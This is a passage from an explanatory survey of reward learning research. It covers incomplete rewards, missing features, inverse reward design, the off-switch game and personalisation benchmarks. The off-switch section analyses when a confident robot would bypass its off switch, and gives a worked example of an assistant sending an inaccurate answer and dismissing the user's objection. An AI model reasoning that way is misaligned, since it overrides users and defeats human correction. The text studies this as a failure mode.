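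The theorem is about the eventual outcome, and an incomplete reward can help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender whose designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but rewarded only the first two. Total utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same eventually happened with every other pair of rewarded attributes. The length example is worse in one respect, because the user loses accuracy and gains nothing they value.

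Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, but this is difficult when nobody can list those attributes. Or the person could keep revising the reward to cover what matters most at the time. They prove that these revisions improve the person's situation if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that incomplete rewards, like incomplete contracts between people, are a fundamental problem and not just the result of poor engineering.

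### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Revising the reward requires someone to notice that it is incomplete. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people but does have one for distance from the table. Because the push also brings the arm closer to the table, the robot learns to stay close to the table.

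Most methods fix β, the consistency of the person's choices, in advance. To handle values outside the space, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer β together with the weights, giving every weight vector a length of 1 to fix the scale. If some vector explains the person's behaviour well, probability moves to that vector and to high values of β. If no vector does, probability moves to low values of β, under which all vectors make similar predictions, so the distribution over weights stays close to the prior. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

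This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond to a push immediately, so the researchers estimate β from the person's effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Pushing straight down brings the arm closer to the table efficiently, so it gives a high β. Pushing mostly sideways is inefficient and gives a low β, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The robot learns less from a push that the known features probably don't explain.

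In the 2018 study, 12 people corrected a robot arm in four tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. In those two tasks, a robot using the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did about equally well. People also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method. The method prevented the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it could not teach the robot what people wanted.

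The 2020 study tested full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
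| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β, with no weight vector favoured |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident belief that they cared about the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. This method would fail in the same way in the length example, because a user who picks the longer answer 80% of the time looks like someone who fairly consistently prefers longer answers. β would fall to zero only if length and accuracy were unrelated.

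In the last case, the error was the opposite, and a preference that the robot could represent looked like noise. The robot's feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a richer hypothesis space makes missing features harder to detect, since some vector will fit almost any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs to detect that no vector fits them all.

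### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, a person can help teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for *feature traces* when β falls below a threshold. To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, a person places its arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The feature's value should fall at every step, so a trace with 39 positions provides 741 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. The robot then uses the correction it could not explain to set the new feature's weight.

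The researchers compared this method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In three tasks with a real arm and an expert teacher, feature traces led to more accurate rewards, whatever the amount of data. In a simulator, 12 people who were new to the method taught three features with 10 traces each. The resulting rewards were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations.

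The difference may arise partly because a demonstration has to show both what matters and how much, whereas a trace isolates one feature. For the assistant with only a length feature, the equivalent of a trace might be a series of equally long answers that become less and less accurate.

However, all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study does not show whether people can identify for themselves what a robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

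### Asking about a neglected feature

A system can also have the right feature but too little evidence about it. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright during a demonstration may pass a laptop at varying distances, even though they want the robot to avoid the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that detects such cases from the variation between demonstrations. A feature should vary more when the person neglects it than when they control it carefully, so the method compares the observed variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either attend to each feature or ignore it.

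High variation in a feature can also mean that the person does not care about it, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns from the demonstrations, it gives each feature its own β, which for the neglected feature is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones.

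In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The researchers then asked 12 people, who all knew the task's four aims, to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed performance, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in performance |
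|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed the behaviour it had learned | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was statistically significant but small, and it depended on the separate β values. Without them, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. With separate β values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what a demonstration is about, rather than from better demonstrations.

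The robot always named the right feature in this study, so only the simulations tested whether the method can find it. The method also chooses from a list of candidate features, so it could ask the user about accuracy only if accuracy were already on the list.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand can leave things out too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written weights as evidence about what the designer wants. Their method assumes that the designer chose weights that work well in the environments they had in mind. The posterior is

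P(w | written weights) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w)

where φ̃ is the average feature totals that the written weights produce in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential term for every reward the designer could have written. In effect, the written weights show only which behaviour is good in the training environment.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training maps contain none. Every weight on lava would produce the same behaviour on those maps, so the posterior for this weight stays as wide as the prior.

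A robot that maximises expected reward uses only the average weights, so a wide posterior does not protect it. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. The average is zero, so the robot would cross the lava to save even one step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw sample weight vectors from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. If one sample gives lava a weight of −10, the robot goes around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions of this rule, which take the worst case for each state or for the whole path, or compare each state with a baseline.

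The robot reliably avoided lava in simple maps where it had a feature for each kind of terrain. It also largely avoided lava when it had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and so did a robot that took the written reward literally. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robot using the new method did worse because the labels are not a linear function of the measurements, which made it harder to find weights that matched the training behaviour and to estimate how uncertain those weights were.

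The same approach helped when two features had always agreed in training. In one test, two sensors identified the target correctly on the training maps, but on the new maps one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The robot could not tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to the square that both identified as the target.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also requires a hypothesis space that contains a good approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the only features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weight vector would describe what the designer wants, and planning for the worst case would then consider only wrong vectors. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any space of rewards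 for which a system can approximate the posterior, but somebody still has to choose that space.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

If a system may have missed something, people need to be able to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that uncertainty about a person's values gives the system its own reason to allow this. In their model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth an unknown amount U to the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the decision is hard only because the robot does not know U. The advantage of letting the person decide is

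Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action. A person who never errs allows it only when it helps them. Letting this person decide can never do worse than the robot's other options, and it does strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person would use it only to prevent harm.

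This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can become negative if the person sometimes errs. The table shows Δ for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean 1. The last column assumes the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
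| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.10 |

In this model, a robot that expects the action to be worth μ > 0 gains from letting the person decide only if the variance of its belief exceeds 2μ/β. If the variance is lower, the robot expects the person's mistakes to lose more value than their knowledge adds, so it has a reason to bypass the off switch.

One objection is that a system therefore loses its reason to accept correction as it learns. This is sometimes appropriate, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a narrow posterior may be wrong. After 100 choices, the assistant in the length example estimates that replacing a short answer with a long one is worth 1.39, with a variance of about 0.06. With β = 1, asking the user would help only if the variance were above 2.77. The assistant would therefore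 send a long, inaccurate answer without asking and treat the user's objection as a probable mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that an overconfident system is hard to correct, but they also show that making a system more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their result assumes that the Bayesian posterior is right, and they left the effects of a misspecified hypothesis space to future work. When the space is misspecified, the posterior is overconfident, and some extra uncertainty makes it more accurate.

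A designer could have the assistant assign some probability to the features missing what matters. Suppose the assistant gives this a 10% probability and estimates that the long answer would then be worth −5. Asking a user who never errs would gain 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, compared with almost nothing before. Seeing more choices of the original kind should not reduce that 10%, because a taste for length and a taste for accuracy both predict that the user will pick the longer answer 80% of the time.

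## How well inferred weights predict and serve real people

Researchers can check whether a hypothesis space suits someone by predicting choices that were not used to infer that person's weights. Simulated users usually choose much as the system assumes, which makes this test easy to pass. With real people, inferred weights have often predicted choices only slightly better than a shared reward model, and sometimes no better.

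### Variational reward factorization

Lee and colleagues tested several methods on both simulated and real users. Their own method, *variational reward factorization* (VRF), is the one that multiplies Gaussians from a person's comparisons to get a single Gaussian over a space of preferences. If comparison i contributes a mean of μᵢ and a variance of σᵢ², the combined mean is

μ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

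Suppose the space has one dimension. One comparison gives a mean of 2 with a variance of 1, and a less informative one gives a mean of −1 with a variance of 4. The first counts four times as much as the second, so the combined mean is 1.4.

VRF then measures how close this Gaussian is to each of a small set of *bases*, which are Gaussians learned from everyone's choices. Each base belongs to one reward feature, and the feature's weight rises as the base gets closer to the person:

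wₖ ∝ exp(−[(μ − μₖ)² + (σ − σₖ)²] / τ)

Here μₖ and σₖ are the base's mean and standard deviation, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With τ = 1 and two bases centred at 2 and 0, each as wide as the person's Gaussian, the person's weights are 0.83 and 0.17. The bases help with newcomers because they already describe common patterns of taste. But σ shrinks with every comparison, so a person's weights can drift towards the narrower bases even if their tastes stay the same.

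VRF also makes less confident predictions when the features disagree. Suppose the first feature favours answer A by 2 points and the second favours B by 2 points. The weighted gap is 1.32 in favour of A, and with β = 1 the Bradley–Terry model would give A a 79% chance. VRF divides the gap by a number that grows with the disagreement, which lowers the chance to 72%.

Each simulated user's reward was a weighted average of ten reward models, as in the tests of LoRe. In the most diverse version, nearly all of a user's weight usually fell on one of the ten. The real choices came from the Reddit summaries and from PRISM, in which crowdworkers talked to language models and scored several answers at each turn. Lee and colleagues turned the highest- and lowest-scoring answers into comparisons, which gave them about 10 comparisons per newcomer for estimating weights. The table shows the share of new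 choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over people in the training data and newcomers.

| | Simulated users, very diverse | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

VRF removed about half of the shared model's errors on simulated users but only about 4% of them on PRISM. Its advantage on PRISM is larger than the variation between training runs, so it is probably real. The other three methods did about as well as the shared model or slightly worse.

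The shared model's accuracy also fell, from 90% on simulated people to 60% on real people. Each simulated comparison paired the user's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite, and the ten reward models evidently agree about most such pairs. PRISM also paired the best- and worst-rated answers, but the choices were much harder to predict. Most of the difficulty with real people is therefore already present in the shared model, which doesn't distinguish between users.

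The results also depend on the set-up. LoRe scored 71% on PRISM in its original paper, against 61% for a shared model, but Lee and colleagues found no advantage for it. The two studies divided the data differently and started from different language models. Using a larger model seems to help little, since VRF improved by only 0.7 percentage points on PRISM when Lee and colleagues replaced its 0.6-billion-parameter model with one of 8 billion. The choice of training loss mattered more. When trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss instead of its own, VRF scored 58.2% on PRISM, worse than the shared model.

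### Calibration

A system that can estimate its chance of being wrong can ask a question or fall back on a safe answer when that chance is high. To measure calibration, Lee and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by stated probability and compared each group's average probability with how often the predictions came true. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| | Shared reward model | VRF |
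|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training comparisons per person | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training comparisons per person | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| PRISM | 8.4 | 2.7 |

The improvement in calibration on PRISM is large, and more impressive than the gain in accuracy. But a system can be well calibrated and still uninformative, for example if it gives a probability of 62% every time and is right 62% of the time. The *Brier score*, the average squared error of the stated probabilities, helps to rule this out. A constant 62% would score 0.236, and a constant 50% would score 0.25. VRF scored 0.224 on PRISM, so it distinguished easy predictions from hard ones to some extent. The shared model scored 0.240 there and 0.260 on Reddit summaries with 100 comparisons, where a constant 50% would have been better.

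Lee and colleagues did not compare VRF with a shared model adjusted only to give probabilities closer to 50%, so some of the improvement may come from less extreme probabilities rather than from information about each person.

### Tastes estimated from Arena votes

The November 2026 study by Fradkin and colleagues gives a much more optimistic picture. They fitted a choice model to 115,396 Arena votes, including votes to reject both answers. The value of an answer x to person i is

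wᵢ·φ(x) + δ − aᵢL(s)

The features φ(x) include thirteen properties of the answer, such as its length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. They also include three attributes of the language model that wrote it: its benchmark score, how much text it can take in, and whether it reasons at length before answering. The constant δ captures anything else people like about that language model. Another language model rated each answer's accuracy, s, from 0 to 10. L(s) is the loss from an imperfect score, and aᵢ is how much the person cares about accuracy. The weights also vary with the prompt.

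Accuracy mattered most. The average user would pick an answer rated 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one rated 3 about 73% of the time. Users differed more on style. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but based on the model's estimates, 42% of users prefer one without and 46% dislike emoji.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated these differences without tracking individual users across votes. Suppose half of all users value a table at +2 and half at −2. When two answers differ only in having a table, the votes split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about tables. Now suppose the answer with the table is also more accurate, and everyone values the extra accuracy at 2 points. If nobody cared about tables, that answer would win 88% of the votes. With the divided users, it wins 98% of the votes from people who like tables and 50% from people who don't, for an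 average of 74%, and the drop from 88% is evidence that users disagree about tables.

The same shortfall would appear if each person liked tables on some days and disliked them on others. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's tastes between votes. The method also relies on the assumed form of the choice model and on tastes following a bell curve across users. In tests on artificial data, it estimated large differences in taste accurately but often misjudged small ones.

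They then simulated users with the estimated range of tastes and predicted how often these users would prefer the answer each method chose to the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

| How the system produces the answer | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks from ten models' answers, knowing only the prompt | 54% |
| Picks from ten models' answers, also knowing the person's tastes | 65% |
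| Picks from ten answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, knowing the person's tastes | 61% |
| Picks a model before it answers, using the prompt and 40 past choices | 54% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro the person's tastes in the prompt | 68% |

The 40 simulated comparisons closed 58% of the gap in value between the first two methods. Much of the benefit requires generating ten answers for every request. Describing the person's tastes in up to four plain instructions takes far less computation and did about as well. Instructions based on tastes learned from 40 choices still provided 63% of the gain from knowing the tastes exactly. Inferred weights may therefore be most useful for writing instructions for a language model, rather than for scoring its answers.

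All these win rates are predictions from the fitted choice model, and Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. The same model is used to choose the answers and to score them, so if it overestimates how much some people like links, those people will get more links and their predicted win rates will rise. Links account for 42% of the gain from adding instructions, and the model counts even broken links. If links were given no weight, the predicted win rate would be 61% for adding instructions and 64% for choosing among ten models.

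The researchers tested the choice model on 12,921 votes held out of the fitting. On a geometric average, it gave the votes people cast about 1.6% more probability than a simpler model did, which assumed the same tastes for everyone and every prompt. This supports the overall pattern of tastes. But personalisation depends on predicting one person's later votes from their earlier ones, which this check did not test.

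### Choosing among many candidate answers

A system can use a person's reward model to serve them by generating many answers and sending the one with the highest score. This magnifies any flaws in the reward model, because each extra answer is another chance for a bad one to score well. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, describe the average quality of the chosen answer by

quality ≈ μ + ρσc√(ln N)

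where N is the number of candidates, μ and σ are the mean and spread of their true quality, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. If ρ is zero, choosing from 30 candidates is no better than picking one at random. If ρ is negative, generating more candidates makes the result worse.

The tests used writing tasks in which the system imitates a particular user, with true quality measured as overlap with the words the user had actually written. When the task was to write titles for research papers, a shared reward model did no better than random choice, because its scores were negatively correlated with quality for 46% of the papers. For product reviews, a separate reward model for each user did worse than the shared one, even though its average correlation with quality was slightly higher (0.43 against 0.40). For 25% of users, the separate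 model gave nearly every candidate the same score, which never happened with the shared model.

These users had the longest histories in each dataset, so a fairly long history does not guarantee a usable personal model. But Zhang and He adapted an entire neural network to each user, which leaves more room for error than fitting a few weights. They also found a remedy similar to VRF's, which was to train the personal reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. With that model, choosing from 30 candidates achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

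Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found a similar weakness in four general-purpose reward models. With 64 candidates to choose from, the best of the four achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement on any of nine datasets, and on questions needing long answers it did no better than a single attempt. A much smaller model, trained to recognise candidates that resembled the user's own writing, kept improving with more candidates.

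Ma and colleagues also tested methods that fit parameters to each user from labelled comparisons, including VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe. The task was to explain why a product or place would suit someone. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters changed the overlap score by at most 0.0008, when typical scores were between 0.15 and 0.27. The parameters were specific to each person, but they made almost no difference to which answer the system chose. The researchers suggest that this is because every candidate answer came from a prompt that already described the user, which left little for the personal parameters to add.

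Both studies measure how closely an answer matches what someone wrote. A person may prefer to read something different from what they would write, so neither study directly measures satisfaction.

### Benchmarks for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise an answer that meets one user's needs. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and another that avoided them, and human annotators confirmed that both were generally good.

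Gemini 3 Flash was the best model both with and without the user's criteria. It chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, when it had no information about the user, and 98% to 99% of the time when it had the criteria, so the task is easy once a model has them. However, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers, which may have helped it. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the", reached 61% to 65%, so a score in the low sixties may be weak evidence of personalisation.

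Methods designed for personalisation did not reliably beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. With a base model of 3 billion parameters and no user profiles, the ordinary model scored 69% to 71%, while the personalised methods VPL, PAL and GPO scored 54% to 65%. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, VPL and GPO beat the ordinary model on two of the three topics. The benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from a person's earlier choices. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how well models use a user profile than about how well they infer weights.

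General reward models became less accurate when given the user's past questions as raw text. Their accuracy usually rose again when another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. On *PersonaFeedback*, an older benchmark of 8,298 cases (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), models similarly chose better when given an explicit description of the user, but not when given excerpts from the user's history. The best models of the time scored about 80% overall but only about 70% on the hardest cases, where the nine human judges agreed only moderately. The judges chose on behalf of invented characters, so the benchmark does not measure how well a model predicts what people choose for themselves.

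### A limit of about 66%

The research company Prolific has tried to predict individual picks on a much larger scale. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, 23,707 people in the UK and the US talked to pairs of anonymous models and cast 50,769 votes for one over the other. The best predictions made from the conversations matched about 66% of the votes.

Several attempts to improve the predictions failed. A language model that read both conversations, along with the voter's reasons for earlier votes, changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Sorting people into hidden groups with different preferences did not help. Prolific also had a language model propose features that seemed to explain people's choices, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation. When the model scored answers on these features without knowing which answer had won, adding the features made the predictions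 slightly worse.

Prolific found stable differences in how people judge. Some voters usually rate the model they pick higher on every quality, while others accept a worse result on one quality for the sake of another. People who showed one of these patterns were 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat it. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences. Knowing a voter's history made it easier to predict whether they would declare a tie, but not which model they would pick.

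This is hard to reconcile with the Arena estimates. If 42% of people had a lasting dislike of tables, their past votes should help predict their future ones. Much of the variation that Fradkin and colleagues found may therefore come from changes between votes. But fewer than half of Prolific's voters made two or more comparisons, and only about a tenth made five or more, so a lasting taste could easily have gone unnoticed.

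### Four explanations and how to separate them

The weak results with real people could be due to too few choices from each person, unreliable choices, the wrong features, or real differences too small to matter.

A lack of choices is the most obvious explanation for the PRISM results, but it cannot be the only one. On Reddit summaries, VRF beat the shared model by only 1.8 percentage points for people who had each supplied 150 training comparisons, though the annotators' strict rubric may have suppressed their own tastes. Some PRISM participants also gave very different scores to the same answer to the same prompt, which is good evidence that some choices are unreliable. Models given the user's criteria did well, which suggests that the right features can matter a great deal, at least when the answers were written to differ on those features. Using other users' parameters did not change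 the results, which fits the view that real differences between people are often small, but this would also happen if the methods had learned nothing useful about anyone.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having several hundred people each make a few hundred choices over several weeks. Everyone would judge some of the same pairs, and some pairs would come up again after people had probably forgotten them.

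| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People often contradict their own earlier choices | Unreliable choices |
| People are consistent, and different people usually agree | Small real differences |
| People are consistent and disagree, and predictions keep improving with more choices | Too few choices |
| People are consistent and disagree, but predictions soon stop improving | Wrong features or the wrong choice model |

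The repeated pairs would also show how accurate any predictor could be. If people repeat their choice with probability a, and the two choices are independent given the person and the pair, the best possible accuracy is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If a is 60%, the limit is between 60% and 72%, so Prolific's 66% might be close to the best possible. If a is 80%, the limit is between 80% and 89%, and existing methods would have a lot of room to improve. Prolific notes that a study of this kind, which it has not yet run, is needed to separate missing information from inconsistent choices. Fradkin and colleagues say that repeated choices by the same users over a longer period would show how much of the variation in taste lasts.

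To test whether the weights serve them, the same participants could then compare three answers without knowing which is which: one tailored to their own weights, one tailored to another participant's weights, and one chosen by a shared model. PReF's test with volunteers did not include a comparison with an answer tailored to someone else's weights.
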